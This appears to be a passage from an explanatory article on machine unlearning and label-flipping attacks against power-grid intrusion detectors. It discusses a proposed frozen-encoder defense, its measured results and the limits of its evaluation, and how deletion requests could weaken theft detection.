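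Other unlearning methods estimate how the parameters would differ if the model had been trained without the bad records, and adjust them to match. The result is approximate, and the surest way to check it is to compare it with a fully retrained model, which removes much of the benefit of avoiding retraining. Full retraining often takes little computing time anyway. *Robust Industrial Cyber-Physical Classification Using Neuromorphic Temporal Embeddings and Hybrid SNN–XGBoost* (Kamoona, Koushkbaghi and colleagues, 2026) reports retraining the final stage of a grid intrusion detector on 78,377 samples in 4.7 seconds. Unlearning is more useful for large purchased models and for federated learning, where the other participants may be unwilling to retrain.

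### Attacks that make a detector forget

Kamoona and colleagues also tested what they call a "machine unlearning attack", which involves no request to delete records. The attacker relabels part of one class in the training data, such as one type of cyberattack, and after the next routine retraining the detector can no longer recognize that class. The idea comes from a 2026 study by Paphitis and colleagues, who found that relabeling 10 to 20% of a class greatly reduced its detection while overall accuracy hardly changed. A utility should therefore check the detection rate of each class before it approves a retrained detector.

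One proposed defense divides the detector into two parts. The first is a neural network, trained once on verified clean data, that converts measurements into a more useful form. The utility then freezes the network and stores its hash in protected hardware so that staff can detect tampering. Only the second part, a set of decision trees, learns from new labels. With 10% of the target class relabeled, the detector's macro-F1 score fell by 0.9%. Detection of that class collapsed at 70% relabeling, compared with 60% for trees trained on the raw measurements.

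That improvement is modest, and the test may overstate the detector's performance. Neighboring input windows share 14 of their 15 measurements. The researchers say they split the data using fixed random seeds, so near-copies probably ended up in both the training and test sets, a problem that inflated other results from the same test grid. The frozen network had also learned from correct labels for these kinds of attack, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well the detector would handle a new kind that appears later.

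Real deletion requests could cause similar damage, although these experiments don't test this. If 20 customers used the same method to steal electricity and all had their records deleted, the theft detector would lose its examples of that method. A utility may have legal grounds to keep records of confirmed theft. When it must delete data, it should log each deletion like any other edit and repeat the approval tests if many requests affect the same feeder or label.
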